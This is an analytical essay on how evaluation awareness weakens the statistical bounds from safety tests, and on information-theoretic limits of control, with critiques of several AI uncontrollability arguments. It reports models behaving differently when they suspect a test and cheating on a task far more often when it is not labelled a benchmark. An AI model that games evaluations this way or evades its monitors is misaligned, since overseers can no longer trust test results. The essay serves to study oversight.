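A system that recognises every test can pass all 3,000 and then fail every time in real use. However many tests there were, they would give no information about how the system behaves in real use.

The more tests a system recognises, the weaker the limit that passing them puts on its failure rate in real use. Suppose a system behaves perfectly whenever it classifies a situation as a test, never classifies real use as a test, and otherwise fails with probability f. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its failure rate in testing is (1 − r) × f. The 3,000 passes show that this rate is below 0.1 per cent, so f may be as high as 0.1 per cent divided by 1 − r.

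| Share of tests the system recognises | Upper limit on failures in real use |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 100% |

The tester usually doesn't know r, and then the 3,000 passes provide no limit. But suspicion alone doesn't invalidate the original limit if it is equally common in real use. A system that suspects a test in 96 per cent of both tests and ordinary tasks will, other things being equal, behave equally well in both. The limit fails when the system can tell tests from ordinary tasks and behaves differently as a result.

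Current models often suspect that they are in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that Anthropic introduced in November 2026. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If a system had this suspicion equally often in testing, always acted on it, and never had it in real use, the limit from 3,000 passes would rise from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent. The 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 does this, because a model can consider the possibility without changing its behaviour.

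Anthropic's own measure is closer to what a tester needs. Investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means this awareness shaped a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Reading internal states matters because models do not always put their suspicion into words, as Anthropic reported in June 2026 about Mythos 5.

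The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a serious gap because, if the model behaved better in those 43 per cent of transcripts than it otherwise would have, the test results are too favourable, and nobody can correct them without knowing by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives an idea of how large the effect can be. The researcher gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the researcher added a line to the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and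 53 per cent with it. Someone who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated its cheating on this task by a factor of almost five. The experiment covered only one task, and the researcher calls the findings very tentative.

Developers can try to restore the statistical limit by training a system to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. They would then need evidence that the training had worked, which ordinary tests cannot provide.

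Inspectors can instead take the sample from real use. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen tasks after the system has finished them, and the system can't tell which ones they will choose, the original calculation applies again. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual release and live monitoring. Inspecting real use finds failures only after they have happened, so it suits mistakes that people can tolerate a few times.

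## How much information does a controller need?

Random inspections show how often a system fails, but to prevent a failure, a controller has to detect the problem in time and have a suitable response. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures both requirements in bits. Its theorems about control hold however clever the controller is, because they depend only on what it can observe and do.

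### Variety, entropy and mutual information

Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and something knocks it to one of them. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control in machines and animals, W. Ross Ashby (1956) called the number of distinguishable states of a system its variety. The dial has a variety of 8, or 3 bits on a logarithmic scale (2³ = 8), so three yes-or-no questions are enough to find its position.

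Variety takes no account of how likely each state is. Shannon's entropy does. If the states x have probabilities p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

When all eight positions of the dial are equally likely, the entropy is also 3 bits. If the dial is at 0 half the time and equally likely to be at any of the other seven positions the rest of the time, the entropy is about 2.4 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits.

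Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If H(X|C) is the average entropy of X that remains once you know C, then

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C).

Suppose a lamp lights up when the dial is at 4 or above. Whether it is on or off, four equally likely positions remain, so it provides 3 − 2 = 1 bit. If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, it provides only 0.53 bits.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

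Ashby describes control as a game played on a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. The disturbance determines the row. The controller sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. In this version, the controller can either leave the dial alone or give it half a turn.

| Dial knocked to | Leave alone | Half a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 4 |
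| 1 | **1** | 5 |
| 2 | **2** | 6 |
| 3 | **3** | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | **0** |
| 5 | 5 | **1** |
| 6 | 6 | **2** |
| 7 | 7 | **3** |

The entries in bold show a strategy that always leaves the dial at one of four positions. No strategy can leave fewer. Each outcome appears only once in each column, so with two columns it can result from at most two disturbances. Eight disturbances therefore leave at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. A controller that can also make quarter turns in either direction has four responses and can reduce the outcomes to two. A controller needs eight responses to bring the dial back to 0 every time.

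This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summed up as "variety can destroy variety". It also has a version for entropy. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance, because the outcome appears only once in that column. The response and the outcome together must therefore have at least as much entropy as the disturbance:

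H(D) ≤ H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and so H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

For the dial, H(D) is 3 bits and H(R) is at most 1 bit, so the entropy of the outcome is at least 2 bits, which is the entropy of four equally likely outcomes.

Varied responses help only if they depend on the disturbance. A controller that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the dial also has a response entropy of 1 bit, but the dial ends up as unpredictable as before. Ashby's full inequality, which amounts to H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R), allows for this. In his words, a regulator's capacity "cannot exceed R's capacity as a channel of communication".

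One of Ashby's exercises uses the law to estimate how much disturbance a ship faces. The captain can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Since these controls are normally enough to keep a ship safe, the gusts, traffic and shoals that call for separate responses should normally amount to no more than 6.3 bits a second.

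Ashby stresses that the law comes from the arrangement of the table, not from the properties of machines. He compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square but three cannot. A new invention can help only by changing the table, for example by adding a column.

### When one response deals with many disturbances

This form of the law requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so it doesn't cover cases in which one response suits several disturbances, which are common.

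Ashby gives an example with five disturbances and four responses, in which the goal is outcome a. One response produces a for the first four disturbances, and another produces it for the fifth, so two responses are enough to hold the outcome constant, although the basic law would require five. If the fifth disturbance never happens, the controller can use the same response every time, without information about which disturbance has occurred.

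If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, then r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/(kc) outcomes. In logarithms, with V for variety,

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k.

The online reference page *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the last term as K and attributes it to buffering. Ashby's example of pure buffering is a tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of blow to almost nothing without sensing them. A fencer without armour, by contrast, has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. A garden fence works like the shell because it stops the dog on every route.

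Several outcomes may also be acceptable. If any dial position from 0 to 3 will do, the two responses in the table are enough. But a controller can reduce the number of outcomes and still leave bad ones. If it always made the opposite choice, it would also leave four outcomes, positions 4 to 7. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) similarly points out that having a different response for each condition does not make any of them appropriate.

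Ashby's game also lets the controller act before the disturbance takes effect. But a thermostat in a water bath responds to a cold flask only once the water has begun to cool. It can't hold the temperature perfectly constant, because it detects disturbances only through changes in temperature. Ashby notes that this matters less when small errors are harmless, since the thermostat can use them to prevent large ones.

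### What observation adds

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller gains by observing a system before acting on it. Let X be the system's state beforehand, X′ its state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which may depend on what it has observed. An open-loop controller acts without observing, while a closed-loop controller chooses its action to fit what it has observed. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

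H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that an open-loop controller can achieve. Each bit of observation therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't look first, either choice leaves the switch equally likely to be at 0 or 1, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that looks first can make sure the switch ends at 0 by flipping it only when it is at 1. It gains one bit of information and removes one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the switch ends at 1 one time in ten. The sensor then provides 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removes the same amount of uncertainty.

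The proof treats observing and acting as separate steps. After the observation, the average uncertainty is H(X) − I(X;C). The controller then acts as one without observations would, but starting with less uncertainty, so it can remove at most another ΔH_open.

This works only if ΔH_open is the largest reduction from any starting distribution, as Touchette and Lloyd state explicitly in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four trays, and the controller can pull one of two levers.

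| Ball starts in | Lever 1 sends it to | Lever 2 sends it to |
|---|---|---|
| tray 1 | tray 1 | tray 3 |
| tray 2 | tray 1 | tray 4 |
| tray 3 | tray 3 | tray 1 |
| tray 4 | tray 4 | tray 1 |

Pulling either lever without looking removes half a bit of uncertainty. Someone who first checks whether the ball is in the first two trays gains one bit of information and can always get the ball into tray 1, which removes two bits of uncertainty. This is more than the half bit plus the one bit gained by checking, but the bound still holds because each lever can remove a whole bit when the ball is known to be in the right pair of trays.

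Some actions need no observation. If the controller could set the switch directly to 0, it would not have to observe it first. Touchette and Lloyd mention the hand brake, which works regardless of the state of the car. An off switch also puts a computer into the same state whatever program was running. People may still need information to decide when to use it.

A controller can also waste the information it has. In another of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, a controller measures an error and subtracts the measurement. If the measurement noise is typically as large as the error, this replaces the error with another of the same size, even though the measurement provided half a bit of information. If the controller subtracts half the measurement instead, it removes half a bit of uncertainty, the most the bound allows.

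The bound concerns only how spread out the final states are. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a more general class of cost functions.

### How fast the information has to arrive

Some systems produce new uncertainty at every step. When you balance a broom on your hand, a small tilt soon becomes a large one, so a single look is not enough. Suppose an error doubles at each step before the controller corrects it:

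next error = 2 × error + correction + disturbance.

A sensor measures the error and sends the controller a short message at each step. Suppose the controller knows the error to within an interval w centimetres wide, and the disturbance adds 1 centimetre of uncertainty per step. A one-bit message halves the interval, the error then doubles, which restores the width to w, and the disturbance widens it to w + 1. The interval grows by a centimetre at every step, without limit. A two-bit message cuts the interval to a quarter, so the next width is w/2 + 1, and the interval settles at 2 centimetres. Alternating between one-bit and two-bit messages also keeps the interval bounded. Its width settles into switching between 3 and 4 centimetres, at an average rate of 1.5 bits per step.

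In 2004 Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published general versions of this result, known as the data-rate theorem. A linear system has a set of modes, and in each mode the size of an error changes by a fixed factor |λ| per step if nobody corrects it. To stabilise the system, the controller must receive more than

Σ log₂|λ| bits per step,

where the sum covers only the unstable modes, those in which errors grow. If a system has three modes with factors of 4, 2 and 0.5, the controller needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The third mode adds nothing, because its errors shrink by themselves. A system with a million shrinking modes and one that doubles its errors still needs only slightly more than one bit per step.

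Any rate above the limit is enough in principle if the controller knows how the system behaves, can influence every unstable mode and receives the messages without errors. On an unreliable link, an average rate above the limit may not be enough. Anant Sahai and Mitter showed in 2006 that the controller must also correct its estimates of past messages quickly enough to keep up with the growing error.

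Touchette and Lloyd derive a similar limit for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. Their example repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with r × x × (1 − x). With r = 3.7825, the sequence is erratic, and someone who knew x to one part in a million would lose track of it within a few dozen steps. But at a balance point near 0.7355, x stays the same. Close to that point, an error grows by a factor of about 1.78 per step, so the controller needs only about 0.83 bits per step to hold x there. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, small adjustments to r kept x near the balance point from step 50 to step 150, and x became erratic again as soon as the adjustments stopped. A controller can therefore hold a system steady with very little information even if nobody can predict what the system would do on its own.

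### Does a good controller need a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have shown in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that regulation requires making a model. Their theorem concerns a system whose state S has fixed probabilities. A regulator takes an action R, and S and R together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

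To see why, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes causes outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2. It could lower the entropy by always causing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it is not optimal. If two actions lead to the same outcome, alternating between them does not lower the entropy, so the simplest regulator uses only one.

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping h". People usually mean much more than this by a model. The mapping may assign the same action to every state, so even a controller that always gives the same response counts as a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copied the state of a very complex system would also count. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the state perfectly, so it does not have to infer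 the state.

The word "good" in the title is misleading too. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, although they consider these unnecessarily complex. *Impossibility Results in AI* notes that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. Low entropy is also a strange measure of quality. Harwood (2024), in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, observes that a thermostat would count as good if it reliably kept a room at a temperature nobody could live with.

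Wentworth's repair gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives information in two stages and must keep something from the first stage until the second. For example, a doctor examines a patient on Monday and leaves a note for a colleague, who chooses a treatment on Tuesday. If the only decision is whether to give a drug when the chance of pneumonia is above 20 per cent, the doctor need only write "yes" or "no". But if the threshold depends on side effects that the colleague will learn about on Tuesday, and could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the doctor must write down the probability itself.

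Wentworth proves this in general for a regulator that makes the best possible decisions and stores as little information as it can. The second stage must also be varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities would sometimes require different actions. The stored information is then equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what the regulator saw in the first stage. The proof assumes that the regulator maximises expected utility. Wentworth was unsure whether his simpler result about imperfect knowledge also held for a regulator that minimises entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case.

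Later theorems also show that competence at many tasks requires a model. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved in 2024 that an agent which makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of the environment's causes and effects. In 2025, they and other colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals with many steps must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and that an observer can work out those predictions from its choices. Suppose an agent will press a button 100 times and must bet on whether a door will open more than k times or at most k times. If it bets on "more than k" until k reaches about 30, and on "at most k" from then on, it is acting as though each press has a 30 per cent chance of opening the door. An agent that pursues only immediate results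 need not have such a model.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but use a weaker definition of "model". They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment can start in some set of acceptable combined states and never leave that set. An observer can treat each internal state of such an agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in. For a thermostat, "heating on" might stand for the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. A fence that keeps a dog in a garden has only one state, which stands for the belief that the dog is somewhere in the garden. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model may be trivial, and that it depends partly on how the observer interprets the system.

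### How much two parties must exchange to agree

Before one party can act for another, the two may have to agree on what matters. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two rational people who start from the same beliefs can, with high probability, nearly agree on the expected value of a quantity after exchanging a limited number of bits. That number depends on how close and how reliable the agreement has to be, but not on how much either person knows.

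Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, studied agreement on many objectives in 2025. He proved that for some sets of M objectives and some starting beliefs, two parties who want to agree to within ε must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × log₂(1/ε).

Specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within ε takes roughly log₂(1/ε) bits, so an accuracy of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. If the objectives are unrelated, information about one does not help with the others. Ignoring constant factors, a thousand objectives would then need about 10,000 bits, less than a page of text, and a trillion would need 10 trillion. More computing power does not reduce this bound, which also grows with the square of the number of parties when there are more than two.

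This is a worst-case result. If a thousand objectives all depend on the same three numbers, the parties need to agree only on those three. Nayebi recommends settling on a smaller set of objectives rather than trying to include every human value.

### Which variety counts

In another of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre in so many ways that describing its movements takes a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can send him a total of 576,000 bits a day, so he can't respond separately to every movement. But if his only task is to hold a bridge, he only needs to know which divisions are approaching it, and that might take a few dozen bits.

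Applying Ashby's law therefore depends on how people count the disturbances. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls this the key assumption in any real use of the law. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* counts only environmental states that require different behaviour from the controller. A controller needs to match only the variety that affects the outcome it is meant to control, which may be a tiny part of the other system's total variety.

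Ashby drew a more sweeping conclusion, writing that Hitler's control over Germany, measured as regulation, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the future would have to test this. The figure would have been a real limit if Hitler had needed to respond separately to every action by every German. But a dictator who only wants to prevent a rebellion can use the same threat against millions of people and have others watch them.

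*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) applies the law to AI agents without the condition on the table, and concludes that an agent can handle its environment robustly only if its internal states and its possible outputs each have at least as much variety as the environment. Taken literally, this would mean that an agent that books train tickets needs a separate state for every arrangement of passengers on the platform. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026), which discusses human control in a world with AI, defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, only variety that could interfere with those goals matters.

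The relevant variety can still be large, and it may grow if B looks for new ways to affect the outcome. Suppose B is a program with 2^80 possible states, and A wants a valve to stay shut. If B can open the valve only by sending a signal down one wire, A can cut the wire and ignore B's states. If B can also send emails, it might persuade an engineer to open the valve by hand, and A then needs a response to every message that could work.

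## What do the inequalities proposed for advanced AI prove?

An AI that ran its own mines and factories would have far more ways to affect people than a program that can only open one valve. Several writers have expressed this worry as an inequality, in which what the AI can do exceeds what any controller can handle. Some of these inequalities are theorems, which follow from stated premises. Others hold in a model, such as a set of equations or a toy system chosen by the writer, and apply elsewhere only if real systems resemble it. Others are analogies, in which the writer borrows the wording of a theorem such as Ashby's law without checking its conditions. Chin and colleagues complain that even long discussions of losing control of AI often fail to establish first what control is. Similarly, most of these inequalities have at least one side that is loosely defined.

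### More effects than a control loop can track

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that no method could keep a self-sufficient AI safe for people in the long run. By this they mean a whole population of machines and code that learns, repairs itself and makes its own spare parts without human help. Their argument has five steps:

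1. Control is a loop. The controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with what it wants and make a correction. Each step has a limited capacity.
2. Every component also affects its surroundings in ways that no sensor records. The number of possible interactions grows at least exponentially with the number of components, and the controller is made of such components too.
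3. The system can therefore control only some of its own effects, and this share shrinks as the system grows.
4. Some of the uncontrolled effects help components to last longer or multiply. Those components become more common, as in biological evolution, without anyone planning it.
5. Machines need different conditions from people. Making computer chips, for example, takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals. The machines gradually change the planet until people can't live on it, which Landry estimates would take less than 500 years.

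The inequality is in step 3. If E is the set of effects that selection can act on, and C is the set of effects that the controller can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct, the claim is that

size of C < size of E,

and that the gap widens as the system grows.

That is probably true, but it is also true of systems that people control easily. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about 10^27 molecules of air. A thermostat keeps the room comfortable by measuring only the temperature, without tracking individual molecules, because their motions average out.

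Ellen recognises that the argument needs a second inequality, and asks whether the possible extent of control is greater than the necessary extent. To answer this, Landry and Ellen would have to measure both in the same unit. They talk about numbers of effects, but Ellen also calls the interactions "in effect, uncountable", and neither gives a rule for when two effects count as different.

Air molecules do not evolve, so the case for uncontrollability depends on step 4. But a controller can hold back evolution without catching every harmful variant. Suppose a variant machine multiplies 10 per cent faster per generation than ordinary machines, and inspectors remove a share r of the variants in each generation. The ratio of variants to ordinary machines then changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − r) per generation. If r is 20 per cent, the factor is 0.88 and the ratio falls, even though the inspectors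 miss four out of five variants. If r is 5 per cent, the factor is 1.045 and the ratio doubles about every 16 generations.

However, r is zero for variants that nobody can recognise. Landry and Ellen would have to show that some variant will always multiply faster, harm people and go unrecognised until it is too late. A hotter planet is a poor example because a thermometer would reveal it. Ellen accepts that machines can measure and locally control temperature and pressure, but thinks that countless other conditions also matter.

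### Objections and replies

In an exchange on an internet forum, a critic argued to Ellen that a civilisation of machines might keep to a rule against exploiting the Earth, just as most Hindus have refused for thousands of years to eat the cows in India. Ellen replied that 4,000 years is a short time in human evolution, and that cows need almost the same conditions as people, while machines do not.

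The critic accepted that the pressure was real but saw no proof that it must always overcome control. The critic could easily imagine toy worlds in which a good enough controller succeeds, and asked what makes the real world different for every possible mind. Ellen repeated the inequality and said that anyone who disagreed would first have to show that the forces of selection are simple enough to model inside the machinery. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because anyone who claims that control is impossible has to show that those forces are never simple enough.

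Ellen had a better answer to the suggestion that engineers could use many safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. This works for aircraft software under stable conditions, Ellen argued, but learning machinery keeps changing into forms its safeguards were not designed for. If ten independent safeguards each have a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, the chance that they all fail in the same year is 10^−30. But if some change has a one in a million chance per year of disabling all ten together, adding an eleventh of the same kind will not reduce that risk.

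Another critic thought that an AI with good aims would notice this danger and design successors that resist it by using codes that correct copying errors. Ellen objected that a code that repairs flipped bits cannot detect whether a newly learned skill is harmful. The objection is correct, but it shows only that such codes are not enough on their own.

Landry and Ellen currently rely on an analogy with biological evolution. To turn their argument into a theorem, they would have to specify the machines, how those machines can change and what the controller can observe. They would then have to prove that a harmful variant escapes every such controller and spreads.

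### The hashiness model

Ellen, who writes online as Remmelt, has tried to get such a proof. In November 2024 he advertised for collaborators in *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (Remmelt, 2024). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He said Landry had formalised the reasoning, but in a mixture of computer programs and analytical language that other researchers could not easily use. He also admitted that "no theorem has been constructed in mathematical notation that proves uncontainability".

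Anders Sandberg, who researches the long-term future, suggested a toy model in which the AI and the controller that tries to keep it aligned are both functions that turn strings of bits into other strings of bits. The functions differ in circuit complexity (the number of simple logic gates needed to compute them) and "hashiness" (how thoroughly they mix their input). The model is meant to show when the controller can still make the AI's function produce a desired output.

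If a function copies 20 input bits to its output without mixing them, a controller can get any output it wants in at most 20 steps by correcting the wrong bits one at a time. A cryptographic hash function mixes its input so thoroughly that changing one input bit unpredictably changes about half of the output bits. With a good hash function, the controller has to try about a million (2^20) inputs on average to get 20 chosen output bits, and about 10^30 to get 100.

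Sandberg's outline contains no inequality, but the simplest one would be

number of tries needed > number of tries the controller can afford.

It is easy to prove that no efficient controller can steer a function if the function is random and the controller can only try inputs and observe the outputs. It is much harder to prove this for a controller that can study the function's circuit. Showing that no efficient method can steer a function that is easy to compute would also prove that P ≠ NP, so such a theorem would have to assume something unproved.

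Even a perfectly mixing function can be easy to restrain at its output. Suppose a valve opens when the seventh output bit is 1. A controller can keep the valve shut by adding one gate that always sets this bit to 0, even if the function itself needs a billion gates. The theorem would therefore need a further premise, for example that the controller can't block outputs or that the harmful ones are too varied to recognise. Ellen partly allows for this, since he wants the model to include how easily a controller can aim for conditions that are safe for people.

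The team planned to draft at least one paper by April 2025. When the project ended, the team described it in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* as "a first, exploratory step". They were still asking whether the resources needed for control grow proportionally, exponentially or in sudden jumps as the important parameters increase.

*Limits to Control Workshop*, which announced a meeting in Louisville, Kentucky, in June 2025, listed two forthcoming papers: one on the limits of control by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, and one on a logical framework by Richard Everheart. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and in November the version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong still had a placeholder for the results. In a talk on theoretical limits to control at the meeting, Sandberg asked, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" A few weeks after the meeting, *Limits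 to Control* (Remmelt, 2025) still listed impossibility theorems among the things that researchers in this field hope to discover.

### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's 2020 paper on controllability gives a much shorter argument about an AI under explicit control, meaning one that carries out every order literally. Someone gives it the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. Yampolskiy concludes that explicit control is impossible, and compares the paradox to the sentence "This sentence is false".

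An order normally divides the possible actions into a set S that complies with it and a remainder that does not. "Disobey this order" would require an action to comply exactly when it does not comply, so

S = the set of all actions that are not in S.

No set satisfies this equation. This gives a small theorem that no machine can comply with every sentence that has the form of an order. The theorem applies to a light switch as much as to a superintelligence, because no position of the switch counts as disobeying the switch, but that does not mean the light is out of control.

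The paradox also does not fit the usual definition of control, because "Disobey!" does not specify any state of the world that the controller wants. "Disobey my next order" does specify one once the next order arrives. If that order is to open a door, the AI should keep the door shut. This is presumably why Brcic and Yampolskiy later wrote in a survey that the uncontrollability of AI holds "under degenerate conditions".

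To prove something about advanced AI, Yampolskiy would need an order to bring about a possible outcome and a proof that no controller can make the AI do so. For the other kinds of control, he relies on a trade-off in which the more an AI interprets what people want, the more decisions it makes for them, until they no longer have control. That is a reasonable worry, but there is no proof that the trade-off rules out every acceptable arrangement. For example, a householder could let an automated house decide when to open the windows and still be able to close them.

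Yampolskiy also argues from the burden of proof. He points out that nobody has shown that advanced AI can be controlled. In a remark that Remmelt quotes, he says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. But the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't prove that it is impossible. Programmers also check software every day, despite Rice's theorem.

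### An inequality that always holds

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, use information theory to set a standard for companies that supervise AI agents. If A is the agents' behaviour and O is the state of the oversight system, they require that

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O).

Both sides are in bits. The left side is the entropy of the oversight system, and the right side is the mutual information between that system and the agents' behaviour.

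This inequality is a theorem, but it can't serve as a standard because it is true of every overseer. One quantity can't carry more bits of information about another than it contains. If an agent chooses between eight equally likely actions, H(A) is 3 bits.

| Overseer | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything without looking | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Tosses a coin to decide | 1 bit | 0 bits |
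| Sees only whether the action is one of the first four | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sees the exact action | 3 bits | 3 bits |

All four overseers satisfy the inequality, including the one who never looks. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", but the inequality cannot show that any oversight fails.

A useful version would include the outcome, as Ashby's law does. If agents' behaviour has 10 bits of entropy and the company can tolerate only 2 bits of variation in the results, the overseer's response must carry at least 8 bits of information about the behaviour. This is a theorem only under Ashby's condition that, for any given response, different behaviours lead to different results.

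Telukunta and colleagues also propose a second inequality, which an overseer can fail:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents.

Here V is variety and G is a "gain" from tools that sort, summarise and pass on what people need to see. The paper gives no proof and introduces V without specifying whether it counts states or bits. If V counts states, a team that can distinguish 10 situations but faces 1,000 needs a gain of 100. If V counts bits, the same team has about 3.3 and faces about 10, so a gain of 3 is enough.

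A padlock with a four-digit code appears to violate this inequality. A thief can enter 10,000 codes, while the lock has only two responses, to open or to stay shut. If V counts states, the lock needs a gain, G, of 5,000. The lock could be said to have that gain because it treats 9,999 codes alike, but if G is whatever number makes a successful controller satisfy the inequality, every successful controller will satisfy it. To predict anything with the inequality, someone has to measure G separately. The paper's three empirical studies classify failures, tools and deployments rather than measuring G.

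Telukunta and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn that the variety facing an overseer may grow faster than the number of agents. If every agent can influence every other, doubling the agents from 200 to 400 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 19,900 to 79,800. They recommend dividing agents into isolated groups, and 200 agents in groups of ten form only 900 pairs. So the system's designers partly determine how much oversight it needs.

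### Controllability as a threshold

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, describe a supervisor as a gate that allows or denies a system's actions. They define the gate's quality by its resolving power (how many kinds of behaviour it can tell apart), its independence from the system it supervises, and its delay.

The system's behaviour has a variety of

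V_a = log₂(1 + M × S) bits,

where M is the size of the range of tasks and S, between 0 and 1, is the share of them that the system can handle. Let V_c be the gate's resolving power in bits. Investment in supervision adds g bits a month, but the gate loses a share μ of its resolving power each month as staff leave and standards drift. Li and Lu call the gate controllable if

ρ* = (μ × V_a + monthly growth of V_a) / g < 1.

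The numerator is the number of bits per month the gate needs to keep up, and the denominator is the number it receives, so ρ* has no unit.

Suppose an AI can handle all of 1,023 tasks, so V_a is 10 bits and no longer grows. If the gate's V_c falls by 10 per cent a month, the gate must gain more than 1 bit a month to keep V_c above 10 bits. Li and Lu also assume that a gate deteriorates faster once it falls behind. In this example, suppose the monthly loss rises to 20 per cent whenever V_c is below 10 bits.

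| Bits added per month | ρ* | V_c settles at, if it starts high | V_c settles at, if it starts low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 15 bits | 7.5 bits |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

In the middle row, the same investment keeps a good gate good but is too small to restore one that has already fallen behind.

These results follow from the equation by simple algebra, but Li and Lu assumed the equation rather than deriving it from how supervisors learn and forget. Their work is therefore a model, and they say that none of their claims has yet been verified on a real system. Some of their own evidence counts against the model. It predicts that the cost of supervision rises with the logarithm of the range of tasks, so going from a thousand tasks to a million should roughly double the cost. Li and Lu acknowledge that measured audit costs instead rise as a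 power of the range. If the cost rose with the square root, the same increase in tasks would raise it about 32-fold.

Li and Lu's estimate of ρ* from real data does not test the formula either. In experiments on scientific peer review, a reviewer found between 21 and 30 per cent of the errors in a paper. If reviewers miss errors independently, it takes about 8.4 to 12.5 reviewers to reduce the share of missed errors to 5 per cent. Li and Lu divide these numbers by two and report that ρ* lies between 4.2 and 6.3 with two reviewers. This ratio involves neither bits nor a monthly loss, so it is not the ρ* in the formula.

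Li and Lu exclude devices that push a system towards a particular state, so a thermostat is not a counterexample. But they mean to cover gates that allow or deny actions, and some very simple gates work. Schneider's two-state monitor, which stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file, has a resolving power of 1 bit. By Li and Lu's criterion, it should collapse if the program can do 1,023 different things. It still works because most of the differences between those things are irrelevant to the rule. To avoid this problem, V_a would have to count only behaviours that the gate must treat differently.

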